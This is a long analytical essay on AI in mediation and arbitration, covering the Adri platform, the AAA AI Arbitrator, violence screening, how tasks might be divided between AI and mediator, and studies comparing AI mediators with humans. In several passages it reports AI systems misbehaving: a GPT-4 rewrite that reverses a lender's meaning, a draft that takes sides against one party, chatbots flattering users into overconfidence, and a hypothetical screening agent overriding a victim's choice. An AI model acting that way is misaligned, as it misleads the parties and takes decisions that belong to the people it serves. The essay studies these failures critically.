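An example from Westermann and colleagues shows why the sender should keep control of the message. A lender demands $1,000 back, calls the borrower the worst friend ever and adds "we are done!" GPT-4 rewrote this as a request to discuss the matter "as friends". The researchers judged that the rewrites kept the important elements of each message, but this one reverses what the lender said about the friendship. A lender in a hurry might send it, and the borrower would then respond to an offer of reconciliation that the lender did not intend.

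The word list will miss a contemptuous message that contains no rude words, and it may flag a harmless joke.

The mediator can press a button to have GPT-4 draft a message. GPT-4 receives the ten most recent messages and an instruction to stay neutral and guide the parties towards a settlement. The mediator can add instructions, then send the draft as it is or edit it first.

In the main example, Jane bought a camera from John and it arrived broken. John blames the postal service. The mediator asks GPT-4 to draft a message requesting the camera's model, value and condition. GPT-4 does so but adds that part of the responsibility lies in packaging the item safely. That is an opinion on the point in dispute, and it goes against John. The opinion does no harm if the draft is private and the mediator deletes it.

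Westermann and colleagues list several ways the mediator's review could fail. A draft might anchor the mediator to one approach when another would have worked better. The mediator might also start relying on the drafts to understand what the parties wrote, which is risky if the model has invented something. The time saving depends on an experienced mediator being able to check a message faster than they can write one, which has not been tested. And because GPT-4 sees only the last ten messages, the mediator has to remember any concession a party made before then.

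**GPT-4 can also intervene directly.** It writes a message in the same way, but the platform sends it straight to both parties. Here, John would have read the comment about packaging as the mediator's view. The prototype intervenes only when a party asks it to. The paper discusses other triggers, such as a long silence, rising anger or a set number of messages.

Westermann and colleagues call this the most radical use of the system and want considerable study before anyone deploys it. They explore it because it could provide some form of mediation in disputes too small to justify paying a person.

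They tested all three features on fictitious disputes and judged the results themselves, without a trial on users. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by an overlapping team, compared LLM and human interventions in 50 written scenarios. That comparison is evidence about the quality of the messages, but not about how well mediators review them. Newer models probably write better drafts than GPT-4 did in 2023, but their mistakes may also be harder for a mediator to catch in review.

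### What the humans behind Adri do

Adri is a commercial AI mediator from Dyspute.ai, a New Hampshire company founded by the lawyer Renee Jackson. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) and Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* describe it in detail. Both articles rely mainly on interviews with Jackson, so they are better evidence of how the company intends Adri to work than of how well it works.

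A case runs as follows:

1. Each party has a private chat with Adri, which has a set of required questions and adapts the wording to the dispute.
2. Adri summarises each chat. The party can revise the summary, and the platform then shows it to the other side.
3. Adri proposes a settlement based on both chats.
4. Each party votes to accept or reject the proposal and can explain why. The other side sees the vote but not the explanation.
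5. The parties continue for up to 15 proposals over seven days. They can react to new proposals from Adri, revise an old one or make direct offers, and Adri can remove hostile language from an offer.
6. If they agree, the platform produces a settlement agreement for them to sign electronically.

The service's base price is $299. Jackson recommends it for disputes between two parties over less than $25,000, such as a withheld deposit or an unpaid refund. She argues that most of these disputes would otherwise not be mediated.

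The human staff work for the mediation providers, including solo mediators and larger organisations, that buy the service. The first version, released in March 2025, was fully automated. Jackson told Mediation Magazine that many testers would have felt more comfortable with a human somewhere in the process. In the rebuilt version, released in January 2026, a provider opens the case, invites the parties and follows their progress on a dashboard.

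The provider can see almost everything there, including the intake chats, votes, shared documents and private explanations. The platform alerts the provider when, for example, a vote comes in or a party has done nothing for three days, and the provider decides whether to step in. Neither article describes a provider approving Adri's messages or proposals before the parties see them, though the platform automatically scores each proposal for quality and each user's input for abusive language.

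Consumers may get less oversight than this. LawNext reported that the company also expected people to use Adri directly, and described the dashboard as part of a separate version for providers. Mediation Magazine says the company has since switched from selling to consumers to selling to providers.

Jackson's example is a provider with hundreds of cases, who leaves alone those that are going smoothly and helps with those that have stalled. This provider uses their time efficiently, but assumes that smooth cases are good ones. A tenant who accepts a poor offer because she is afraid of her landlord will vote quickly and sign the agreement. Her fear may be obvious in the intake chat, but the provider has to open the chat to see it, and they have little reason to open it when a case settles in two days.

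Adri is also more directive than many human mediators. It proposes terms before either party has made an offer, which a facilitative mediator would not do. Jackson says it does no legal analysis and does not estimate how a case would turn out in court, so it isn't evaluative in the usual sense. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), a workshop study with 12 university students, reports that the more actively an AI mediator guides a team, the more people question its neutrality and accountability.

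Jackson's pilot programmes with providers had only begun to produce case data when Mediation Magazine interviewed her, so it is too early to know how often providers step in, or whether the parties do better in those cases.

### Why AI-led mediation is neither centaur nor cyborg

Adri does everything from the first interview to the draft agreement unless the provider monitoring it interrupts, so the provider isn't working as a centaur. The provider isn't working as a cyborg either, because a whole case can pass without the provider and Adri interacting.

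The closest match to AI-led mediation is the self-automator, but a self-automator can check the finished work before passing it on. Here, the parties get each message as soon as the AI produces it. A conscientious provider might also read every line of the case, unlike a self-automator.

Once the mediator takes over from the AI, the case becomes an ordinary mediation or one of the other arrangements. Taking over a case is harder than mediating it from the start, because the mediator has to read two intake chats and perhaps a dozen proposals, then win the trust of two people who have been dealing with a machine. The mediator also learns private information from both sides, as in a caucus, and has to avoid revealing it.

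### An arbitrator who signs the AI's draft

The American Arbitration Association has put a human decision between its AI and the parties. Its AI Arbitrator handles construction disputes between two parties that can be decided on documents alone, with claims of up to $25,000 according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). Both sides have to agree to use it. Two of the association's own publications set out the workflow, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) and a web page titled *AI Arbitrator*:

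1. The claimant files the claim and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to respond, and the parties then submit their evidence and arguments in three stages of ten business days each.
2. The AI summarises the claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties check its summaries.
3. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's roster. Either party can object to the choice.
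4. The AI summarises the key issues, and the arbitrator reviews and edits the result. The AI then analyses those issues, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing.

The award is due within five business days after the parties' feedback stage ends. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award.

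The association describes the AI's role in two ways. Under its rules, the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision" that the human arbitrator reviews and finalises. According to its web page, the AI is mainly a tool for analysis and summaries, and only the human decides. Both descriptions can be formally true, but which is more accurate in a given case depends on how much the arbitrator does before signing.

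The association estimates that the system cuts costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25% in documents-only construction cases. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributes these estimates to early testing, but doesn't say how many cases the association tested or how it calculated the savings. The association sells the service and so has an interest in these numbers, which are best treated as provisional until someone independent checks them.

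In a commentary on Mondaq, a lawyer with more than twenty years in practice objects that the association had published no firm guidance on how thoroughly the human arbitrator must review the submissions and the award. He also asks what will happen to that review once a high volume of cases makes it routine. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, published in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, the lawyer Omer Er argues that the human must be an active editor, not a "passive endorser".

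The association partly addresses this by giving arbitrators special training in reviewing the AI's analyses and making them responsible for catching errors. The rules require arbitrators to act diligently and in good faith, and the association can remove those who do not. The law firm Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) also describes an arbitrator who assesses the case summary and directs the AI's analysis, rather than only signing off at the end.

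Still, the rules do not require the arbitrator to read the evidence before the draft award, or to compare the two. Pipkin, an arbitrator who helped test the tool, says in *From Skeptic to Steward* that arbitrators will revise the award "when necessary", but an arbitrator who reads only the draft may be unable to tell when it needs revising. An arbitrator who studied the whole file independently would use up some of the time the AI had saved. It is hard to say what the parties would give up for the lower cost without knowing how much review the early tests included.

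Human approval serves a different purpose in arbitration than in mediation. The parties in a binding arbitration cannot reject the award, so the arbitrator's review is their main protection against a bad draft. Nor can one party easily leave, because pausing the case requires both sides to agree. In mediation, each party can refuse the deal or walk out, which protects them from bad terms but can't undo a message that has convinced one of them that the mediator favors the other side.

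### One hostile message between separating parents

This invented example uses generic AI systems, not a specific one such as Adri, which is meant for small claims and workplace disputes. Nadia and Tom are separating and have a six-year-old son, Leo. Tom is late to collect him, and Nadia writes: "You left Leo waiting forty minutes again. You don't care about him. Next time you won't see him at all."

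The message contains a complaint that Tom can answer, an insult, and a threat to keep Leo from his father. The threat may only be anger, but a mediator would want to find out.

**Drafting between sessions.** Nadia emails the message to Tom and copies the mediator. Tom reads it as she wrote it, so the AI has no effect on how he takes it. A few days later, the mediator asks an LLM to summarise the week's emails, and the summary includes "disagreement about punctuality at handovers". If the mediator has read the emails, they will notice that the threat is missing and call Nadia, but if they read only the summary, they will go into the next session expecting to talk about timetables.

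**AI interviews before the session.** When the AI asks Nadia about recent problems, she types the same words, but Tom doesn't see them. A good interviewer would ask what she meant by the last sentence and whether she is worried about Leo's safety, and would quote her in the report. The mediator could then speak to her before the parents meet. A poor interviewer might reply that Tom's behaviour sounds selfish. Nadia would then arrive at the session more certain that she was right, and the mediator would not know why unless the report included the AI's replies.

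**Private live suggestions.** Nadia posts the message during a joint text session, and Tom and the mediator see it at the same moment. The LLM privately suggests that the mediator say, "You both want Leo to feel secure. Could we agree on a rule for late pick-ups?" The mediator has to judge this draft while Tom is typing a reply. She likes the question but thinks it is too early, because Tom has just read a threat to take his son away. She asks both parents to pause and opens a private chat with Nadia. Ten minutes later, she uses the suggestion almost word for word.

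**AI-led mediation with a human on call.** Before Nadia's message goes out, the AI offers her a calmer version: "I'm worried about Leo waiting when you're late. If it happens again, I'd like to review the schedule." She accepts it. Tom apologises and promises to be on time, and the AI moves on to the school holidays. Both parents are answering quickly, so the inactivity alert does not go off. The mediator has no particular reason to open the case unless the system also flags threats that involve a child.

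If Nadia was only venting, the new wording has spared them a fight. If she meant it, Tom has agreed to a schedule without knowing that she may stop him from seeing Leo. Her original message may still be in the log, but the mediator has to read it and ask her whether she meant it.

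## In an emotional dispute, which tasks suit the AI and which the mediator?

A common proposal is for AI to handle the information in a dispute and the mediator to handle the emotion. Nick Chan, a lawyer who directs a dispute resolution centre in Hong Kong, argues for this split in a column for The Standard. He begins with a British dispute over £2,000 that had lasted three months. In 2019 the parties tried Smartsettle ONE, a program that helps each side adjust its bids, and settled in under an hour. Chan thinks the program worked because they were arguing about a single sum of money. When a dispute also involves relationships, reputation or dignity, he wants software to organise the documents and a person to steer the talks.

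There is a good case for this split. An LLM can read a long file in seconds, and a mediator who spends less time on paperwork has more time for the parties. People also stay in charge of the work that depends on trust. Lina, a business mediator interviewed by Garcia Ayala and colleagues, thought that AI could replace judges, who weigh evidence, but not mediators. (Lina and the other mediators' names below are the researchers' pseudonyms.)

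People in a dispute often express information and emotion in the same sentence. A demand for a refund can be both a figure and an accusation, and a request to turn down the temperature can really be about a dead uncle. It is therefore more useful to consider the mediator's tasks one at a time, asking what each requires, how much of that an AI can perceive, and what harm a mistake could do.

### What mediators want from AI

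Garcia Ayala and colleagues asked their 21 mediators where AI could help and which parts of the work it should leave alone.

| Help the mediators wanted | Number out of 21 |
|---|---|
| An AI co-mediator that supports the session without taking over | 16 |
| Live note-taking and suggested questions | 10 |
| Drafting the agreement | 8 |
| Live charts of the parties' positions | 6 |
| A first draft of the agenda | 4 |

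These numbers are based on what came up in interviews of about an hour, so a mediator who never mentioned agendas may still want help with them. The interviewers also invited people to imagine a tool "even if it seems magical", so their answers describe what they would like a tool to do, which may be more than AI can do.

The 16 who wanted a co-mediator wanted different kinds of help. Kai wanted a list of the issues with the interests behind each one, and Ivy wanted suggestions for when the parties were stuck. The researchers also report that 16 were interested in AI reality testing, but their coding scheme has no separate category for it, so fewer may have asked for it specifically.

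The researchers then took three difficult cases from the interviews and sketched an AI agent for each: one to keep mediators to a plan, one to chart the parties' positions and one to screen for partner violence. They did not build or test any of them. The failures they describe are thought experiments, which can reveal a design flaw but not how often it would cause a failure.

### Intake

At intake, the mediator has to reach both parties, get their consent and find out what the dispute is about. Juan, who mediates small claims, called much of this "menial labor" and thought automated voicemails and consent forms would noticeably lighten his caseload. Another mediator said that referral forms contain three or four sentences at best, and imagined a chatbot that makes the first call and gathers the missing details. Juan would prefer text because he finds robots on the phone annoying.

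An AI can get most of the information this work needs because the party can type it. Mistakes usually do little harm. If the AI gets a date wrong or misses an unpaid invoice, someone will probably correct it at the first session.

Zara, a workplace mediator, wanted to go further and have AI profile the parties in advance, using a questionnaire that sorts people by how they handle conflict. This is riskier because a mediator who has read that someone is "competitive" may interpret an ordinary objection as an attack, and the party cannot correct a label they never see. Having the AI report what each party wrote, without assessing their character, would be safer.

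### Safety screening

Intake also has to establish whether one partner has been violent or controlling. A frightened person may agree to terms that leave them or their children in danger, and the mediation itself can provoke an attack. *Efficacy of family mediation and the role of family violence* (2014) reports that family mediators in Australia have a legal duty to screen for violence and coercion and to refer unsuitable cases to court.

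Mediators can miss violence even when they look for it. In *Detecting Intimate Partner Violence in Family and Divorce Mediation*, Ballard, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues (2011) studied 61 cases at two clinics in Indiana. In 30 randomly chosen cases, each parent privately completed a questionnaire about specific acts by the other parent in the past year, such as shoving or choking. The mediators didn't see the answers and relied on the clinics' usual methods, which included searching court records and asking about the history of conflict. They nearly always spoke to each parent alone beforehand.

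At least one parent reported physical violence in 20 of the 30 cases. The mediators recognised it in 6, were unsure about 3 and reported no violence in the other 11. In the 10 cases where neither parent reported violence, the mediators never said it was present, though they were unsure about 2.

Most of these mediators were law students, and with only 20 cases, the true share of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. Still, the students had completed the 40-hour course that Indiana requires and had received extra training on violence every semester. The severity and frequency of the violence did not predict whether they noticed it, although only a strong relationship would show up in a sample this small.

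Whether people report violence depends partly on how they are asked. Ballard and colleagues cite an earlier study of couples in marital therapy, in which 6% of wives mentioned violence when they listed the main problems in the marriage. When a therapist interviewed them separately and asked directly, 44% reported it, and 53% did so on a checklist of specific acts.

Rossi, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of Intimate Partner Violence and Recommendation for Joint Family Mediation*, tested this with 741 people at a court mediation service in Washington, DC. Trained staff, who were not the mediators, interviewed each party alone. They asked general questions, such as "Has there been violence in your relationship?", in a randomly chosen half of the cases and a list of questions about specific acts in the rest.

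| Reported by | General questions | Specific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Women: violence by the other party | 52% | 59% |
| Men: violence by the other party | 25% | 51% |
| Everyone: fear of the other party | 17% | 40% |
| Cases at high risk | 26% | 53% |

The researchers counted a case as high-risk if the parties reported at least three of four things: violence, injury, fear and a weapon. Some of the difference in that row comes from the wording, because the specific list included scratches and small bruises while the general version covered only serious injury. The difference for men is harder to dismiss. Many of them apparently did not think of being slapped or shoved as "violence" until someone asked about those specific acts.

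A computer can ask a fixed list of questions, and some people may find it easier to answer on a screen. *Electronic Health Record–Based Screening for Intimate Partner Violence* (Lenert, Rheingold and colleagues, 2024) tested this in primary care. Screening identified past-year partner violence in 1.5% of patients who answered in private on the examination-room computer, against 0.1% when staff asked aloud. With the computer, the clinics also screened 65% of their patients instead of 45%. The system needed only a questionnaire and an alert to the clinician, so this task may not need an LLM's conversational skill. These patients answered inside a clinic, whereas a party who answers an intake chatbot at home may have a partner who reads their phone.

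AI might also find violence that nobody reports. The hospital models in *Leveraging multimodal machine learning for accurate risk identification of intimate partner violence* estimate risk from medical records. Given one patient who has experienced partner violence and one who has not, the best model rates the first as higher risk more than 80% of the time. But that model uses clinical notes and radiology reports, which a mediator doesn't have. Even in hospitals, researchers present such tools as a way to flag cases within an assessment led by a clinician, according to the 2026 review *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence*.

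An LLM that reads a party's messages has less information to work with, and its performance can depend on the language. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots in nine languages, with 3,528 responses. In the scenario, a woman whose partner tracks her phone has stopped arguing and wants help with a letter that would amount to giving in. The chatbots could write the letter or recognise the control and decline. How well they protected her varied sharply with the language, and they did not do consistently better in languages with more training text. A mediation service that uses an LLM with parties in several languages would have to test it in each one. The letter is also uncomfortably similar to the calm messages conceding a point that mediation software often produces.

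### What to do once someone reports violence

A mediator who detects violence still has to decide what to do about it. Evidence from health care suggests that screening achieves little by itself. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Evidence Summary* concludes that questionnaires may identify women who have experienced recent violence reasonably well, but that trials did not show that screening reduced later violence. In Washington, the programme officer kept cases out of joint mediation about as often with the specific questions as with the general ones, but the specific questions changed which cases he kept out. About 21% of cases screened with the specific questions were both high-risk and kept out, against 11% with the general ones. His decisions followed reports of fear more closely than reports of violence, injury or weapons.

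Victims also don't always want their cases excluded from mediation. Ana, a divorce mediator, sometimes accepts cases with signs of domestic violence when the affected person clearly chooses to go ahead. One client told her that giving up some legal rights was worth it to avoid a long court fight that would keep her married. Three other mediators interviewed accept such cases if they think mediation may help the victim.

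Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined a screening agent for Ana's situation. It interviews each party privately and combines their answers with legal records, tone of voice, facial expressions and hesitation to assess risk. It keeps assessing during the sessions and tells the mediator to stop if the risk passes a threshold. The researchers assumed that it would outperform existing screening questionnaires, some of which catch only 30% of victims according to a 2009 review.

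They describe two ways this agent could fail. First, it could misread the people. An abuser may be calm and articulate, while a traumatised victim may stammer, contradict herself or sound hostile, so an agent that relies on how people present themselves could rate him cooperative and her unstable. Second, it could judge the risk correctly and stop the mediation, which would take away the way out that Ana's client had chosen. Better accuracy would help only with the first failure, because in the second the agent would be applying a rule to a decision that belongs largely to the client.

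A mediator could make the opposite mistake and accept as the client's own a choice that the abuser has dictated. To tell a free choice from a dictated one, the mediator needs time alone with the client and has to ask what she expects to happen if she goes to court instead. The parties can also mediate without sharing a room. Holtzworth-Munroe, Beck and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial that compared court with mediation in separate rooms or by video for parents who reported high levels of partner violence.

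The evidence supports using software to ask every party the same specific questions, provided that each party really is in private. A trained person should read the answers and decide what to do. Garcia Ayala and colleagues reach a similar view after criticising their own design, and suggest that a mediator might ask the AI to show any evidence of coercion, or the lack of it, in a session. The mediator can then read the passages and judge them, which a risk score alone does not allow.

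### Calming the parties

Mediators calm a dispute partly through their own behaviour. Mae, who handles small claims and workplace cases, aims to be "the thermostat, not the thermometer", setting the mood in the room instead of reacting to it. To do this, she has to notice when someone is about to lose their temper and stay calm while people at a low point in their lives fight, as she puts it, the way children do.

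In a text exchange, the AI and the mediator have the same words to interpret. Ivy wanted a "tone-meter" that would rewrite an angry message about a missed pick-up as a brief, friendly one. In a room, the AI misses more. Mae doubted that it could read subtle nonverbal cues. She said this by early 2025, and newer systems may read faces and voices better. But a mediator also interprets a person's silence using what happened in the last hour and what that person said in private.

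The researchers' planning agent shows what can go wrong with live advice. Caleb was mediating between Central American and Armenian students at a school where the two groups often fought. He brought in Jose, a junior mediator who shared the Central American students' language and background. Those students spoke some Spanish slang with him on the side. Jose got caught up in the emotion and began telling them they had done wrong. The Armenian students withdrew and the mediation stalled, so Caleb quietly cut Jose off and moved the conversation on.

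The imagined agent would have helped Caleb and Jose agree beforehand on tone, language and the main issues. During the session it would have alerted them privately whenever one of them strayed from the plan. Garcia Ayala and colleagues argue that it would have flagged the slang as a breach of neutrality, even though the slang was a useful improvisation that built rapport. The mediators would also have had to handle the alert at a delicate moment, while dealing with the students.

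The example is more ambiguous than they suggest. The Armenian students did withdraw, and Caleb thought Jose had lost his neutrality, so an alert might have been welcome. But Caleb needed to know how the Armenian students were taking it. An agent that compares the conversation with a plan doesn't measure that, and would send the same alert whether they were amused or furious.

A wrong move in an emotional dispute does a lot of damage because the parties react at once. Zara's request for a bank of questions and techniques to consult in real time is easier to meet safely, because she chooses when to look. Hale and Gratch's experiment measured how an AI mediator's messages affect people's emotions, which is different from helping a human mediator judge the moment.

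### Caucus

A party has to trust the mediator before admitting in caucus that their claim is weak or that they are afraid, and has to rely on the mediator's discretion afterwards.

People admit some things only because a particular person seems safe to tell. Ivy ran a 30-minute session that seemed to go well, but afterwards the husband messaged her that his wife was verbally abusive and that they could not do this together. Ivy said she would not have noticed otherwise. An AI reading the transcript would presumably have missed it too.

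It is uncertain whether he would have told a chatbot. Garcia Ayala and colleagues doubt that this kind of trust extends to an AI whose role and access to data are unclear. The primary care trial suggests otherwise, at least for direct questions, since patients disclosed more to a screen than to staff. The two views are compatible, because a person may tick a box about violence on a computer and still want to talk to a human about what happens next. How far people feel heard by a machine is a separate question from how much they disclose to it.

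Leaking a confidence is the most damaging mistake in a caucus because it can't be undone. An LLM that receives both parties' confidences and writes to both could reveal one by accident, perhaps by proposing the exact sum a party had privately named as its limit. A mediator can make the same mistake. It is safer for the mediator to hold the caucus and use the AI beforehand to prepare questions, without giving it one party's secrets to use in messages to the other.

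### Reality testing

Parties often overestimate what they would get outside mediation. Sophie, the divorce mediator who thought pushing an agreement would be overstepping, also felt unable to tell people they were too optimistic. She wanted AI to act as a "second voice" and give them the probabilities: "AI can do that. I can't do that." Ella, who mediates business and workplace disputes, imagined a decision tree, a diagram of the likely outcome at each stage of a court case.

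The arithmetic of a decision tree is simple. Suppose a woman claims $100,000 from a former employer. She has a 50% chance of getting past an early motion to dismiss and then a 40% chance at trial, so her chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, and the claim is worth $20,000 on average. If the case costs her $15,000 whether she wins or loses, going to court is worth $5,000, so an offer of $12,000 looks good. But if her chance at trial is 60%, the claim is worth $30,000 on average, or $15,000 after costs, and the same offer looks poor.

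An AI can do these sums instantly and can explain the relevant law, though someone has to check the explanation. It has much less basis for choosing between an estimate of 40% and one of 60%, because the choice may depend on how a witness comes across or on a document that neither side has mentioned. If the estimate is wrong, the party may refuse a good offer or accept a bad one, and may never learn of the mistake.

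Sophie's proposal also has a problem that better estimates would not solve. If she brings the AI into the session, the parties have good reason to treat its forecast as part of her service. A mediator who believes she should not tell someone they will probably lose is still telling them if she uses software to do it. Opinion 518 would allow a lawyer-mediator to make such a prediction herself, so the objection comes from her idea of her role. A mediator with this objection could instead give each party an empty decision tree to fill in with their own lawyer. The AI would do the arithmetic and show how much the result depends on each guess.

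### When the parties bring their own chatbots

A client may introduce an AI forecast before the mediator does. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys complain that clients' use of AI has made cases harder to resolve. They say it gives clients unrealistic expectations about their claims, introduces wrong or irrelevant case law, and leads them to second-guess their lawyers more often.

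These lawyers are reporting impressions and did not measure how many settlements fail for this reason. They also have a stake in the third complaint, because some clients may be right to question their advice. People also overestimated their cases long before chatbots existed.

The complaint is still plausible. A chatbot usually gets one side of the story, and LLMs tend to agree with the person using them. Two people in the same dispute could each describe it honestly, get an encouraging answer, and arrive at the mediation convinced that they will win. Because the answer looks like an independent opinion, that conviction may be harder to give up than a mere hope of winning.

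The mediator can test the chatbot's forecast without saying who would win. In a caucus, the mediator can ask what the party told the chatbot and what they left out, then suggest asking it for the strongest version of the other side's case. If the chatbot cited a court decision, the party's lawyer should check that the decision exists and applies.

### Proposing options

An LLM can be useful when a dispute has many issues, because it can go through more combinations of terms than a tired mediator can. Hale and Gratch's LLM mediators proposed trade-offs much more often than untrained people did. But to propose a good trade-off, the AI needs to know what each party would really accept, and people conceal this when they negotiate.

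A single figure is the riskiest kind of proposal for an AI to make. Lina described a case in which an AI's suggested settlement number "became a bit of a problem" because it anchored the negotiation and stalled progress. Anchoring means that people judge later offers against a number they have already heard. A party who might have accepted $40,000 may refuse it after an AI has suggested $55,000, even if nobody knows how the AI arrived at that figure.

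This is one anecdote, and a human mediator's number can also anchor the talks. An AI's number could have a stronger effect if people consider it objective, or a weaker one if they distrust AI. But Lina's case shows that even an optional suggestion can do harm, since nobody had to accept the figure.

The researchers' visualisation agent has a related weakness. Noah, a senior business mediator, described a lawyer who came to posture rather than reach agreement. Noah focused instead on the chief executive and the finance director, who could settle. For cases like this, Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined a screen that charts each side's position and marks the zone of possible agreement, the range of terms both sides would accept. They hoped the chart would show that an extreme demand was an outlier, so the mediator would not have to say so.

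Suppose one company would take $400,000 and the other would pay up to $600,000, so any figure between the two would work. But the first company's lawyer announces that his client won't consider less than $1.5 million. The agent charts what people have said, so the screen shows a gap of at least $900,000, even though the companies' real limits overlap by $200,000. The lawyer's bluff now looks like a fact about the dispute, with the same standing as everyone else's position.

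Noah would then have to either leave the misleading chart on the screen or visibly take sides by removing the lawyer's demand from it. Without the screen, he could talk to the finance director instead. Garcia Ayala and colleagues intended the agent to chart only what the key stakeholders said, but someone still has to decide that a party's own lawyer doesn't count as one.

The company that sells the AI may add its own bias. The researchers point out that an agent priced per agreement could favour quick settlements, and therefore the party best placed to decide quickly.

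Most of these problems are smaller if the AI gives its options only to the mediator. The mediator can ask for several packages instead of one number, discard those that would insult someone, and raise the rest as questions once both parties have stated their own positions. The researchers also recommend specific "what if" questions, such as "What happens if one party rejects the terms?" When the parties disagree only about money and both want a quick answer, as in the £2,000 case, an algorithm that works directly with their bids may be all they need.

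### Drafting

Drafting is the task after intake that best suits an AI. By this stage the parties have agreed on the substance, and the remaining work is to write it down completely and consistently. Ivy compared drafting to writing flowcharts and thought its resemblance to programming made it a good fit for AI. For example, an agreement about a house that two people will co-own has to cover what happens if one wants to sell, if the other can't afford to buy them out, or if they disagree about the price.

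Before signing, everyone is most likely to miss omissions and smooth but vague wording. For example, a clause that says the parents will "communicate respectfully about changes" may replace a rule they argued over for an hour about how many days' notice to give. The mediator should check the most disputed points first, because small changes in wording matter most there.

Agendas are similar, except that they determine what people talk about and in what order. A party whose main grievance appears last, under "other matters", may conclude that the mediator has already taken sides. Emma, who works on disputes between tribes and the federal government, wanted ChatGPT to summarise her raw notes, which would save time. She and the others who asked for this help expected to review and revise the draft themselves.

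### Which tasks to delegate, share or reserve

Three considerations help decide whether a task suits the AI or the mediator: whether the mediator can check the AI's work before it affects a party, whether someone can undo a mistake, and whether the task involves a decision for which a person should answer. These are more useful than giving the AI the informational tasks and the mediator the emotional ones, which is the wrong division for some tasks. Estimating a party's chances in court looks informational, but the estimate can harden a position or frighten someone into a poor deal. Asking about violence is among the most emotional parts of the job, yet a fixed list of questions on a private screen may work better than a conversation.

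| Task | Division | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, consent forms and basic facts | Delegate | Mistakes are cheap and easy to correct |
| Safety screening | Share: software asks, a trained person decides | Specific private questions detect more, but the decision can endanger someone |
| Calming the parties | Reserve, with suggestions when the mediator asks | Parties react before anyone can check |
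| Caucus | Reserve, with AI help to prepare | Depends on trust, and nobody can undo a leak |
| Reality testing | Share: AI calculates, the party and mediator examine the assumptions | The result depends on uncertain estimates |
| Proposing options | Share: AI suggests privately, the mediator selects | A figure can anchor the talks |
| Drafting | Delegate the first draft | Everyone can check it before signing |

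This division of tasks is based on interviews, thought experiments and screening trials, most of which did not involve an LLM. It suits a heated dispute between people who have to keep dealing with each other. Less checking may be acceptable when two strangers are arguing over a small refund, particularly if they would otherwise have no mediation.

Better AI would change some of this division of tasks. A system that estimated court outcomes accurately should have a larger part in reality testing, and one that judged the mood in the room well could give better advice on timing. Even with better perception, the decision on whether Ana's client may mediate would still call for someone whom the client can question and who is accountable for the result.

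The mediators disagree about where this leads. Sophie looked forward to a time when AI runs the sessions and she reads the transcripts, "summoned only if there's an issue". Ivy's 30-minute session is a difficult case for that plan, because she learned of the issue only when the husband wrote to her afterwards.

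## How does AI mediating alone compare with human mediators?

How much a human supervisor can add to an AI mediator's work depends on how well the AI mediates alone. If it mediates badly, a competent person can improve the result just by taking over. If it mediates better than the supervisor, each intervention risks making the result worse, as when a chess player overrules a modern engine. The AI may also be better than the supervisor at some tasks and worse at others, so the supervisor needs to know which tasks the AI does better.

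Five studies address this question directly. The two older ones, from 2024, used models that are now well out of date. Tan and colleagues compared messages that people and GPT-4o wrote for invented disputes. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that drafts joint statements for people who disagree about politics.

Three more studies appeared in 2026. Hale and colleagues asked outsiders to judge interventions in recorded disputes, and Hale and Gratch tested an AI mediator in live ones. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Jamie Bergen and Sarit Kraus tested AI in pre-mediation. The studies differ most in who the human mediators were and who judged the results.

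| Study | Human mediators | Who or what judged | Contact with the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | The researchers, who had no mediation training | Evaluators without mediation training | None |
| Tessler and colleagues | Participants trained for the task | Members of the group | Written opinions, no conversation |
| Hale and colleagues | Novices recruited online | Other people recruited online | None |
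| Hale and Gratch | Novices recruited online | The outcome, and an LLM that rated emotion | Live text chat |
| Bergen and Kraus | "Professional" mediators | The party being prepared | Live conversation with one party |

None of the five compared an AI with an experienced mediator who handled a whole dispute between two people.

### A live dispute over the jersey

Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller in the jersey dispute against GPT-4o. They used an AI buyer because many human buyers in KODIS never get angry, and they wanted disputes that needed mediation. Without a mediator, 54% of the disputes ended with someone walking out, about three times the rate in KODIS.

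Some sellers negotiated without a mediator, some with an AI mediator, and some with one of 50 novice human mediators. In the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini read each new message and scored the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the score was above 7, GPT-5 wrote a message to both sides. The novices read nearly the same instructions as the AI, which listed reasons to step in, such as personal attacks, deadlock and misunderstanding. If the parties reached an agreement, the novice earned a bonus of up to $3, depending on how much of the possible joint gain the agreement achieved.

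| Mediator | Disputes | Walk-outs | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Novice human | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

The AI group did best, but differences this large could easily arise by chance (p = .53, where researchers usually look for a value below .05). The gap of 10.7 percentage points between AI and human mediators has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the AI could plausibly do anything from preventing 30 impasses in every 100 disputes to causing 8 more. An experiment would need roughly 340 disputes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

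Disputes with a novice mediator failed slightly more often than disputes with no mediator. That difference may also be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think the novices helped, so doing better than they did is only weak evidence of skill at mediation.

The mediators differed most clearly in what they wrote. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the novices. In one message, the AI offered the parties two packages. In the first, the buyer would apologise briefly, and the seller would remove or update the review and give a 20% store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund and both would post neutral updates. One novice wrote only that both sides would have to make some compromises.

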